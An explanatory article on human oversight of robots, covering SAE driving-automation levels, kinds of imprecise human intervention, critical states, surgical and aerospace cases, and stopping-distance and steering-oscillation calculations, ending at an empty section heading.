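# Human oversight of robots where an imprecise intervention can cause harm

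## What is a human intervention on a robot, and what makes it imprecise?

Human oversight of robots means keeping a person in a position to change what a working robot does. That person, the overseer, may watch the robot the whole time, as the driver of a car with automatic steering should, or sit in an office and answer its requests for help. An intervention is any human act that changes what an operating robot does, such as stopping it, taking over its controls or answering a request for help. Overseers intervene to prevent harm or to improve the robot. Interventions also have physical effects, and a badly timed or mistaken one can injure someone in driving, surgery and similar work.

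Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLIF* that a robot can learn from people who correct it poorly, and can end up performing better than they do. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the work favourably but cautioned that some applications may not tolerate poor interventions and may need highly trained overseers. The article named no such application and gave no reason.

### Where a person can enter the loop

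A robot runs a loop in which its sensors measure the surroundings, its software computes an action from the measurements, its motors or brakes carry out the action, and the sensors then measure the result. In a robot that has learned its behaviour, the software computes the action using a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions from sensor measurements.

Driving consists of several such loops, one inside another. The standard vocabulary for them comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The outermost, strategic loop covers where to go and by what route. The tactical loop inside it covers whether to overtake, when to change lanes and how fast to go. The innermost, operational loop consists of split-second corrections to steering and braking that hold a lane or avoid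 a sudden obstacle, so a person who intervenes there has the least time to get it right. SAE International groups the tactical and operational work together as the "dynamic driving task", which excludes route choice.

An overseer can intervene in four ways. The simplest is a stop, in which the person orders the machine to halt and the software controls how it stops. Some driverless vehicles, for example, may have an emergency lever for passengers. When someone pulls it, the vehicle either moves to the shoulder, if there is one, or stops in its path. In a takeover, the person directly controls steering, braking or the equivalent in place of the software.

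A person can also intervene by giving advice, which means supplying a fact or a suggested path that the software uses while it keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

The fourth point of entry is the policy itself. Engineers can record what a person does during a takeover and train the policy on the recording, which changes how the robot behaves afterwards. A person can also review recorded situations later and label each one with the action the robot should have taken. This labelling is a correction but not an intervention, because it does not affect a robot while it is operating, so a mistake in it cannot hurt anyone at the time.

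### Who has to respond

A vehicle's design determines which of these acts a person must be ready to perform. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (software that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). The human role changes most between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | What the software does | Who must respond when something goes wrong |
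|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed, but detects and handles only some hazards | The driver, who supervises throughout and acts without waiting for a prompt |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all of the driving within set conditions | A "fallback-ready user", usually in the driver's seat, after a request to intervene or an obvious failure such as a burst tyre |
| 4, high automation | Does all of the driving within set conditions and also handles its own failures | The software; anyone on board is a passenger |

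The set conditions in the table can include road type, weather, speed, area and time of day. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. At Level 2 the driver has to bring the vehicle to that state. At Level 3 the software requests that the fallback-ready user resume driving, and it continues to drive for at least several seconds to give them time to do so. The user then decides whether to stop or drive on manually. At Level 4 the software must be able to reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

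A person in the Level 3 role need not watch the road but must respond when alerted. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which someone can notice without having monitored the phone. A Level 2 driver cannot wait for an alert and has to notice that the software is making a mistake, choose a response and carry it out.

The numbers describe the manufacturer's design intention. They do not measure how well a system performs or how well a person plays the assigned part, so a Level 2 driver who stops watching is still the driver. SAE International also rejects fractional or qualified levels. The "Level 2+" of car marketing, which often means hands-free driving on motorways, is Level 2 in these terms, and the driver still supervises. (The British Standards Institution lists the twin text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*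 (2021), as current but under review.)

Ordinary motorists oversee the driving systems that are spreading fastest, because the market has been moving towards Level 2+, which requires the most from the driver. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the shift to cost, weak demand and liability, since the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above while the driver stays responsible at Level 2. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its Level 3 system from the revised S-Class and EQS.

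Companies that test or run automated vehicles employ other kinds of overseers. A safety driver sits in the vehicle, supervises the automated driving system and can take over. Safety drivers often ride in prototypes of Level 4 vehicles, which SAE International classifies as Level 4 even though a test driver has to supervise them. The label can mislead because the person in the test car has to watch as closely as any Level 2 driver, although the finished product will need no supervision.

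A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle from outside it, in real time and over a data link. SAE International's definition also includes a person who stands beside a car and parks it by holding down a button on the key fob. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, calls remote assistance an important operational function for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. A remote driver can steer badly, while a remote assistant can give a wrong answer, which the software then follows competently.

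### Two jobs for one act

An intervention can protect people immediately and also provide data for training the robot later. It succeeds or fails at protecting people within seconds, and nobody can undo an injury. Its effect on training appears only when engineers retrain the policy and run it again. Before retraining, they have time to inspect the record and discard or reinterpret bad examples. If they miss one, every vehicle that runs the retrained policy may repeat the error.

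In principle, one person could guard the robot and another could label its recordings later. Luo and colleagues point out that labelling after the fact is often unnatural where timing matters, as it does in robotics and driving. It is more natural for a person to watch the policy run, take over when it goes wrong and then hand control back, so that the policy can be trained on the takeover. Training a policy on corrections given in this way is called interactive imitation learning, and the person who supplies them is called the "expert", however good or bad the corrections are. In a car on a public road, this means that the same foot movement has to both keep the car safe and serve as a training label.

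The claim by Luo and colleagues and the caveat in VentureBeat can therefore both be true. The claim is about what a robot can learn from a poor intervention, while the caveat is about what the intervention does to people nearby as the robot learns.

### The kinds of imprecision

An intervention is imprecise if it is late, unneeded, wrong in direction or size, or based on a mistaken fact. These kinds overlap, since a driver who brakes late will often brake too hard, but each harms the two jobs in a different way.

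A late intervention is the right action begun too late to be enough. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. Depending on how late it comes, the braking may reduce the impact or achieve almost nothing. It is also a poor example for the robot to copy, because the policy would learn to drive up to the same point and brake hard there. They argue that it would be much better for the policy to learn to avoid the situation that made the braking necessary. They reason that "it's easier to detect a mistake than it is to optimally correct it", so their method treats the intervention as a sign that the robot's preceding action was bad.

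On that view, even braking too late to avoid the obstacle has some teaching value, because it marks the approach as a mistake. The car is only an illustration, and Luo and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated bodies and on a real robot that handled objects, where a late correction does not put a pedestrian at risk.

An intervention is unneeded if the robot was already handling the situation. Suppose a Level 4 system is driving a car in a high-speed convoy with small gaps between the vehicles, and the person in the driver's seat asks for the controls although the system has given no alert. SAE International notes that human drivers may not be able to drive safely in such a tight convoy, so the system may delay the handover until it has moved the car out. Without the delay, the person's request would create a new danger. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to give up control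 on request without such a delay, because the person may have noticed a fault that the software does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part.

Unneeded interventions are difficult to count because once a person has taken over, nobody can observe what the software would have done. They can also mislead a robot that learns from them. Luo and colleagues do not require the correction to be good, but they assume that people are more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly. A nervous overseer who brakes during good driving therefore teaches the robot that it made a mistake.

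An intervention can be well timed but wrong in direction or size. A car in a tight curve needs a steady steering angle. If a driver takes the wheel halfway round and the software lets go at once, the driver has to supply that angle immediately. Too little steering sends the car towards the outside of the curve, and too much sends it towards the inside. SAE International gives the tight curve as another case in which a Level 4 system may hand over gradually, as the driver's steering shows that they are fully engaged again. When a robot learns from interventions, this kind of error does the most harm to a policy that copies the human's action, and less to one that learns mainly from the fact that the human stepped in.

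The fourth kind of imprecision is an intervention based on a mistaken fact. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An unoccupied Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. Its system then sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

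No crash followed, and five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The investigation has not yet determined a probable cause, and the preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered as it did. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, so no human had to respond for the car to remain safe, and the car was already stationary when the prompt went out. The assistant needed only to answer correctly, without any need for speed or fine motor control. If engineers later used that answer as a training label, the software would also learn to misclassify a school bus with its signals on.

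Regulators are still investigating Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In December 2025, after earlier reports of the problem, Waymo notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

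A missed intervention is a failure to intervene when an intervention is needed. It is separate from the four kinds of imprecision because there is no act to assess for timing or size. For example, a Level 3 user may be asleep when the software requests help. SAE International still counts that person as the fallback-ready user, because the role is set by the system's design and doesn't depend on whether the person performs it. As a last resort, some vehicles make a controlled stop in the current lane with the hazard lights on, which leaves a stationary car in the path of traffic. A missed intervention also leaves a misleading record for training. If a training method treats each intervention as a sign of dissatisfaction, it can't distinguish an overseer who was asleep from one who was satisfied.

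## Which uses of robots cannot tolerate an imprecise intervention?

How much harm an imprecise intervention can cause depends on what the robot is doing. If an overseer stops a warehouse arm two seconds late, it may dent a box, but the same delay could let a blade resting against an artery cut it. Five questions help separate uses that can tolerate such errors from those that cannot: whether anyone can undo the harm, whether the overseer has time to respond before it happens, whether it is safe simply to stop, how many of the available actions would be acceptable, and whether the error could hurt people nearby.

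### The five tests

Reversibility matters most, because it determines how much harm results from failing any of the other tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review by a different group from the developers of RLIF, notes that an engineer can often restore a program to an earlier version, but rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken. Every physical trial also takes robot time and supervision, and wears the hardware. If a person can put the scene back as it was, a late or wrong intervention causes little more than the work of doing so.

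A task passes the time test if a person can notice the first sign of trouble, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs. A slow robot can pass in a task where the same robot would fail at full speed, so designers can partly influence the result by limiting the robot's speed.

Stopping a robot is usually the easiest intervention to get right, because the overseer does not have to judge the direction or size of a correction. Where stopping is safe, an overseer who is unsure can stop the robot first and then decide what to do. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its overseer cannot do this and must find an action that works.

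Choosing an action takes more skill when fewer actions are acceptable. If almost any action is acceptable, a clumsy correction works as well as a skillful one.

Exposure refers to the people an error can reach. A fence can keep people away from a robot arm in a factory, but a city can't separate pedestrians from every car. Bystanders have not agreed to the risk and often can't see an intervention coming. A surgical patient has agreed to the operation but can't move out of the way while under anaesthetic.

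### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, formally define a state as "critical" if it matters greatly which action the robot takes there. Their example is a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, the car can hold its speed, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side with much the same outcome. If the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, the only acceptable action is to slow down immediately.

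The definition builds on reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a robot can learn an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward it would collect if it took action a in state s and acted well from then on. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less than immediate ones. A state s is critical when

(highest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions) > t

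where t is a threshold that the designer picks. The left-hand side measures how much worse the robot would do, on average, by acting at random than by choosing the best action.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car has five options: brake hard, slow slightly, hold speed, speed up slightly, or steer slightly to one side. On an empty road, braking hard is worth 8 and each of the others is worth 9. The average is 8.8, so the gap between the best option and the average is only 0.2. When the car ahead brakes, braking hard is worth 9 and each of the others is worth 1. The average falls to 2.6 and the gap rises to 6.4. With a threshold of 3, only the second state is critical.

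Huang and colleagues also give a version that needs no reward estimates. It uses the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions. A state is critical when the entropy falls below a threshold, meaning that the policy concentrates on a few actions. This works only if the policy spreads its choices widely in states where the choice of action matters little. A policy trained only for reward may always pick the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that the policy concentrates on a few actions only where the choice matters. They still found the version based on Q more reliable in practice.

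Both versions describe the robot's own estimate, which may be wrong. For example, a car that has not learned to stop at red lights will not treat a red light as critical. Huang and colleagues call this a false negative, and reason that a person who notices one should take control immediately.

The formula also misses states in which all actions are equally bad, because it only compares actions with one another. Once a car is too close to an obstacle for braking or steering to change the outcome, every action has a low value, the gap between the values is near zero, and the state no longer counts as critical. An overseer who reacts too late may intervene in such a state, so counting acceptable actions cannot replace checking whether the overseer has enough time.

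People seem to concentrate their interventions in critical states, including unneeded ones. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people recruited online six moments from a policy playing the video game Pong and asked whether they would take control in each. Only two of the moments were critical, with the ball about to reach the paddle, and people chose to step in mostly at those two. Yet almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar moments would still have taken over. An unneeded intervention in Pong loses a point at most, and the participants were only answering a question. But if drivers or surgeons behave the same way, their unneeded interventions will fall mostly in the moments that leave the least room for error.

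### A precise task that tolerates imprecise help

In the main physical test of RLIF, the method that learns from poor corrections, Luo and colleagues had a robot arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of only 1.5 mm. The arm had seven joints and relied on camera images alone. A human operator watched and corrected it with a 3D mouse, a hand controller that moves in all directions. The policy reached a 100% success rate within six rounds of practice. The whole process took 20 minutes, including computation and robot resets. In a second task, the arm learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

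The last few millimetres above the hole are a critical state by any reasonable threshold, since most movements from there will miss. The other four tests explain why a clumsy operator could still help. A missed insertion normally leaves the peg beside the hole, and a reset returns the arm to where it started. The operator can take as long as necessary to stop the arm, and stopping it at any point does not make things worse. Nobody has to stand within reach. The finished policy must be precise, but the operator can be imprecise during training because a failed attempt requires only a reset.

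The result therefore provides no evidence about tasks in which mistakes have serious consequences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that supervision, for instance by a safety driver, might make it safer to run an unfinished policy, and they list the safety of such learning as a topic for future research.

### Surgery

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon controls every movement by moving handles at a console, and the instruments copy the motion. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of technology in the operating room, puts this at level 1 on a six-level scale of surgical autonomy, which is separate from the SAE scale for cars. Most of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023 had low autonomy, according to *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery.

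A few machines already alter tissue by themselves. *Surgery 4.0* cites lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that mill bone to make room for an implant. The surgeon sets the parameters or approves the plan, aligns the machine with the patient's body, and supervises while it runs a programmed sequence. Most of the precise human work comes before the machine touches tissue, when there is still time to check it.

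Learned policies are harder to check in advance because they choose their movements as they go. The best-known example is SRT-H, a system that performs part of a gallbladder removal on a standard da Vinci surgical robot. It places clips on the artery and the bile duct, then cuts between them. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which the system had encountered in training. It completed all eight without human intervention.

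The system made errors but corrected them itself. Every three seconds, one part of the software processes recent camera images, selects the next step and determines whether the current movement needs a correction. It outputs an instruction in words, such as to move the right arm to the right, and a second part turns the words into motion. Videos on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the software redirects it to one.

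*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the robot still relied on people to load new clips and change tools, and paused while they did so. Courthouse News reported that researchers also had to correct the robot at times during its training sessions.

Nobody intervened in the eight procedures, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a surgeon has to step in. The sample is also so small that, even if every future gallbladder resembled these eight, the robot could need help in up to about 31% of procedures, at the 95% confidence level. The gallbladders were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and a bad cut would have ruined only a specimen. Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself*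 (2025) that the team ran the robot "quite slow" so that people could intervene. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives its speed as nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

The gallbladder procedure shows how much the answers to the five tests can vary within a single operation. If a gripper misses, it can open and try again, and a surgeon who takes over has many acceptable moves. If the scissors cut the wrong tube, nobody can undo the cut, although a surgeon may be able to repair the damage. Stopping is usually safe while the instruments are approaching the tissue, but it is less safe if a vessel is bleeding, because the bleeding continues.

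*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked that their positions resembled those in the training data, and handed over control. The surgeon then signaled each next phase with a keypress and could take back control at any moment. The policy completed three of four operations, each without the surgeon touching the instruments between the first approach and the final cut.

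In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm started in an awkward joint configuration at the handover, and a safety mechanism that monitors joint limits aborted the attempt before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. The flawed handover did little harm because the robot had not yet begun to cut and a surgeon was there to do the work. The policy chose a new action five times a second, so a surgeon surprised by a bad movement could hardly react before the next action and would have to halt the sequence instead of correcting a single step.

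Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, gave the robot a more forgiving job. Their system held and moved the camera while a human surgeon removed a kidney from a live pig. Gao and colleagues ran it in two such operations, with these results:

| Surgeon | Length of operation | Share of time without human intervention | Manual corrections of the view |
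|---|---|---|---|
| Department chair, 27 years' experience | 16.2 minutes | 90.8% | 0 (people only wiped the lens) |
| Surgeon with 5 years' experience | 35.4 minutes | 76.6% | 4 |

Each surgeon operated on only one animal, so the figures cannot show that experience made the difference, but Gao and colleagues' explanation suggests it may have. In the second operation, the pig's bowel became distended and fluid leaked, which they attribute partly to the surgeon's handling. The software misidentified the swollen bowel as connective tissue and moved the camera when it should have kept it still. The camera touched the bowel and its lens became dirty, so people had to clean it and restore the view. Gao and colleagues found no injury that they could attribute to the camera's movements.

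Corrections to a surgical camera can be fairly imprecise, because the surgeon can still use a slightly wrong view and can wait for a better one. They do interrupt the operation, though, and correcting a robot that helps with stitching could interrupt it more seriously. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates learned policies for suture following, in which a robot assists with the thread while a surgeon stitches. If the surgeon had to put down the instruments to correct such a robot, they would have to leave a stitch half-finished.

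Even when a human makes every movement, an instrument can move unintentionally while the human's hand is disconnected from it. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports a test on a live pig in which a surgeon used a pedal to disconnect the handles from the instruments, moved the hands to a more comfortable position and reconnected. The instruments should stay still while the handles are disconnected. In 42 of 46 releases of the right-hand handle, the instrument moved by less than 1 mm, and in the other four it moved by between 2.6 and 17.8 mm. These figures measure movement, not injury, but nearly 18 mm is more than ten times the tolerance of the peg task, and a reset may not undo harm inside a living body.

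### Aircraft, nuclear sites and spacecraft

The pilot of a large uncrewed aircraft sits at a console on the ground, sets the autopilot's route and height, and takes over when something goes wrong. The aircraft cannot stop in the air. The nearest equivalent to stopping is a programmed procedure for lost contact, in which the aircraft may climb and circle until the link returns.

An American border-patrol drone, a Predator B with a wingspan of about 20 metres, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after two mistaken interventions. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's console had locked up and that he had switched control to the one beside it without first matching their levers, a step the checklist required. One lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did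 not know why, so he shut down the ground station, expecting the aircraft to start its lost-contact procedure and climb. Without an engine, it kept descending until it hit the ground, though nobody was hurt.

Switching consoles was a reasonable response to a frozen screen, but the pilot did it incorrectly. The pilot's second action would have been sensible if the engine had been running. A pilot in level flight often has minutes to deal with a fault and many acceptable actions, but the time helps little if the pilot has misunderstood the fault. Close to the ground, the pilot has little time and few acceptable actions, and people below are at risk in both situations.

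Remote handling of nuclear material is slower work. Operators move mechanical arms from behind shielding, or use cameras to drive robots through areas where radiation is too strong for people. A wrong movement can tear or drop a container, and the contamination may take years to clean up. But the material usually stays where it is if the arm stops, so the operator can pause and ask a colleague.

Even stopping a robot can mean losing it if people cannot enter the area to retrieve it. In October 2011, operators lost contact with Quince, a tracked robot, inside a damaged reactor building at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan after its communication cable snagged, and they had to abandon it there. The incident injured nobody and was not a clear case of a wrong correction, but it shows how a fault that a technician could fix in a workshop becomes permanent where people cannot go.

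Astronauts and ground controllers use robot arms in space to grip satellites and move equipment. A free-floating object has no floor or friction to stop it, so it keeps moving after even a small push. In November 1997, the crew of the space shuttle Columbia released a solar research satellite called Spartan, which failed to begin its planned manoeuvres. The arm's operator tried to grip it again but got no signal that the hold was firm. As the arm backed away, it apparently bumped the satellite, which began to turn at about two degrees per second.

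The satellite was turning only once every three minutes, but mission control called off a further attempt to catch it with the arm. The crew reversed the error three days later, but only by sending two astronauts on a spacewalk to catch the satellite by hand. An arm that strikes the spacecraft itself could do damage that nobody aboard can repair.

### Where driving falls

The table below has separate rows for a car standing in a car park and a car on a motorway, because the results of these tests depend on the driving situation. The entries are judgements about typical conditions, and unusual circumstances could change any of them.

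| Use | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time to respond | Is stopping safe? | Acceptable actions | Who is exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion in a laboratory | Yes, by a reset | Ample | Yes | Few near the hole | Nobody within reach |
| Surgical clipping and cutting | Not fully, after a wrong cut | Very short at the cut, longer on the approach | Usually, unless there is bleeding | Few at the cut | The patient |
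| Large uncrewed aircraft | Not after a crash | Often minutes in level flight, seconds near the ground | No | Many in level flight, few on landing | People below and in other aircraft |
| Nuclear remote handling | Only slowly, after a release | Usually ample | Usually, though it may strand the robot | Few while gripping | Workers, and the public if material escapes |
| Space manipulator | Sometimes, at high cost | Short at contact | For the arm, but a loose object keeps moving | Few at contact | Crew nearby |
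| Car standing in a car park | Usually nothing to undo | Ample | Already stopped | Many, if the car stays put | People close by, if it moves |
| Car on a motorway | Not after a serious crash | Often seconds or less | Not in a live lane | Few when traffic ahead brakes | Occupants and other road users |

Braking for no reason has no effect when the car is standing still, but at motorway speed it can surprise the driver behind, and stopping distance grows faster than speed. The tolerance for an imprecise intervention can also change within seconds on the same road, as in the highway example from Huang and colleagues.

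An imprecise intervention on a stationary car is tolerable only if it leaves the car stationary. In Austin, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could have kept waiting, but a remote assistant put people in danger by wrongly answering "No" when asked whether the bus's signals were on. Wrongly answering "Yes" about a bus with its signals off would have been an equally large factual error, but the likely result would have been a short delay.

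A surgical team also has more control over timing than the overseer of a car. It can often schedule the handover before the irreversible step, as the surgeon did with the rabbits, and can slow the robot while it works. On a motorway, the critical state may begin when another driver brakes, and the overseer has to respond at whatever speed the car is travelling. Surgeons, pilots and reactor operators all need a specialised licence, but anyone with an ordinary driving licence may supervise a Level 2 car in those conditions.

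## Why does a small or late correction matter so much in a moving car?

At motorway speed, a car can cover more ground while its overseer is reacting than it does while braking. During the response time t, the car continues at its full speed v and travels a distance vt. The brakes then slow it at a rate a, which takes a further v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

distance = vt + v²/(2a)

For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs about 64 m to brake to a stop at 7 m/s², an assumed deceleration for hard braking on a dry road. If an overseer takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car travels 45 m before braking begins, so it needs about 109 m in total. A response time of 2.5 seconds raises the distance before braking to 75 m and the total to about 139 m.

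Suppose a stationary obstacle first becomes visible to the overseer when it is 110 m ahead. The table shows the outcome at different response times.

| Response time | Road left for braking | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 65 m | Stops just short |
| 1.6 s | 62 m | 6 m/s (20 km/h) |
| 2.0 s | 50 m | 14 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 2.5 s | 35 m | 20 m/s (73 km/h) |
| 3.0 s | 20 m | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |

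Braking a tenth of a second later can turn a near miss into a collision at 20 km/h. Under steady braking, a car loses more speed in each metre than in the one before, so if it has slightly too little road to stop, it will still be moving fairly fast when it hits the obstacle.

The two response times come from road engineering. The US Federal Highway Administration puts normal response times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and notes that the 2.5 seconds used in road design is longer than at least 90% of drivers need. According to the US National Academies, a response includes seeing the hazard, recognising it, deciding what to do and starting to move, such as moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake. These figures describe people who are already driving. The overseer of an automated car may need longer, because they must also judge whether the software has noticed the hazard.

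The example assumes harder braking than road designers do. The Texas transport department, TxDOT, uses about 3.4 m/s² in its stopping-distance table. At that rate, the car would need about 177 m to stop with the faster overseer and 207 m with the slower one, so it would not stop in time with either.

### Two degrees of steering

Steering errors can leave even less time. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of clearance on each side. If it is angled 2° from the lane at 30 m/s, it moves sideways at 30 × sin 2°, or about 1.05 m/s, and reaches the lane line in about 0.86 seconds. An overseer who took 1.5 seconds to respond would start steering when the car was about 0.7 m over the line. At 5 m/s, the same 2° error would leave about five seconds.

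Very little steering can produce such an error. In a simple geometric model that ignores tyre slip, a car with 2.7 m between its axles, travelling at 30 m/s, turns through 2° in one second if its front wheels point 0.18° off straight. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, that is less than 3° at the steering wheel. A real car would need somewhat more because its tyres slip, but someone who grabs the wheel in surprise can easily turn it that far.

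Undoing the error takes several steps. Straightening the wheel stops the car from turning but leaves it pointing towards the line. The driver then has to steer the other way to bring the car back, and straighten the car before it crosses to the far side of the lane. The driver can make any of these corrections too large or too late.

### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Engineers who study pilots have a simple mathematical description of this problem, the crossover model. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, treat the person and the vehicle as a single feedback loop. In the model, the vehicle moves back towards its target at a rate proportional to the error that existed a moment earlier:

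rate of correction at time t = ω × (error at time t − τ)

Here τ is the total delay, including the person's reaction time and any lag in the machine. The crossover frequency ω, in radians per second, measures how forcefully the person corrects. The person can largely cancel disturbances much slower than ω but has little effect on much faster ones.

Suppose a car is 0.3 m left of the lane centre and ω is 3, so the driver moves it back at 0.9 m/s. When the car reaches the centre, the driver is still responding to the error from τ seconds earlier, so the car continues to the right. The driver then overshoots in the same way when steering back to the left.

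Whether these swings die out depends on the phase margin:

phase margin = π/2 − ωτ

The formula expresses timing as an angle, with 2π radians for a full swing from side to side and back. A correction that lags by half a cycle, or π radians, pushes the car the wrong way, because the error has reversed by the time the correction takes effect. Even without any delay, the car's position lags the correction by a quarter of a cycle, because the correction sets how fast the car moves back and the position takes time to change. Delay adds another ωτ. The phase margin is the amount by which the total lag falls short of π. If it is positive, the swings shrink. If it is zero, they stay the same size, and if it is negative, they grow.

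At ω = 3, the margin reaches zero when the total delay is about 0.52 seconds. The car would then weave from side to side about once every 2.1 seconds.

People's own delay uses up much of that allowance. McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 3.25 radians per second and a delay of 0.33 seconds for trained operators whose control sets the acceleration of what they are steering. Keeping a car in its lane is this type of task if the driver relies on nearby lane markings and has little view ahead. These figures leave a phase margin of about 0.5 radians, which another 0.15 seconds of delay would remove unless the operator corrected more gently.

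Gentler correction restores the margin. Halving ω from 3 to 1.5 doubles the tolerable delay to about 1.05 seconds. But when disturbances are slow, the typical error in the model is roughly inversely proportional to ω, so the car would also wander about twice as far from its line. At low speed there may be room and time for that. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports one-way delays of up to 750 milliseconds between a remote driver's steering command and the vehicle's response, and describes the system as safe only below 20 km/h. Delay affects software too. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), an automatic controller keeps to its lane less well when its camera images arrive late.

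Van der El, Pool and Mulder (2019) point out in *Measuring and modeling driver steering behavior* that the model applies only to a task in which a person sees a single error and tries to reduce it. Drivers can see a bend coming and start steering early, which compensates for their delay. They also accept most positions between the lane markings and steer mainly when they get close to an edge. The 0.52 seconds is therefore not a threshold at which real cars begin to weave.

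Related models have nevertheless worked on real roads. In *Estimation of automobile-driver describing function from highway tests*, three drivers drove an instrumented saloon car on a straight road while a motor disturbed the steering and a camera measured the car's position in the lane. The researchers fitted a model of the same general type to the drivers' responses.

McRuer and Krendel also caution that models of this type cannot adequately describe behaviour over periods shorter than 5 to 10 seconds. This limit matters more for overseers, because an emergency takeover may be over by then. Their measurements also come from motivated, well-trained people giving the task their full attention. Someone who has just looked up from a phone probably has a longer delay. They also have not had time to study the road ahead and may at first react only to the error in front of them, which is when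 delay does the most harm.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

Pilots have sometimes made an aircraft swing more violently by trying to steady it. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes a severe case that began with a fault in the automation.

On 26 January 1960, a T-38 training jet flying at high speed began to pitch slightly up and down. The aircraft's automatic stabiliser was causing the motion, and the pilot was applying no force to the stick. When the pilot switched the stabiliser off and took over, the aircraft almost at once began to oscillate at 1.2 cycles per second. Within a cycle or so, the forces on the aircraft reached about five times gravity in alternating directions, and they later rose to eight times, close to the design limit. The aircraft recovered when the pilot stopped trying to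 control it. Taking over was a reasonable response to the fault, but it set off a much larger oscillation than the one it was meant to stop.

The National Research Council prefers the term "pilot-involved" oscillation, because most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design. Practice cures the milder oscillations that occur while a pilot is getting used to an aircraft. Seven of the 15 oscillation incidents during testing of Saab's J-35 fighter in 1960 happened when a pilot was flying it for the first time. But practice does not cure oscillations caused by excessive delay in the controls, which the Council says can defeat even the best and most experienced pilot in a demanding task. By the same reasoning, training an overseer can't remove the delay in a vehicle's steering or data link.

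People also tend to correct more forcefully when they have less room. In one test, an F-14 fighter with deliberately slowed backup controls handled well as it approached a tanker aircraft to refuel, until it was about 1.5 m from the refuelling basket. On contact it pitched up so violently that it ended above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°. During a similar event on a later flight, instruments recorded that the pilot's control movements tripled in the seconds before contact, as the pilot went from holding formation within feet to aiming at the basket within inches. A driver who takes over beside a concrete barrier may also start correcting more forcefully. In the crossover model, this raises ω and reduces the delay the driver can tolerate. Gentle practice on an open road would not reveal the problem.

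A pilot can often end an oscillation by letting go of the stick, since most aircraft are stable when left alone. Letting go is riskier in a car, which will leave its lane at the next bend if neither the driver nor the software steers.

### The moment of transfer

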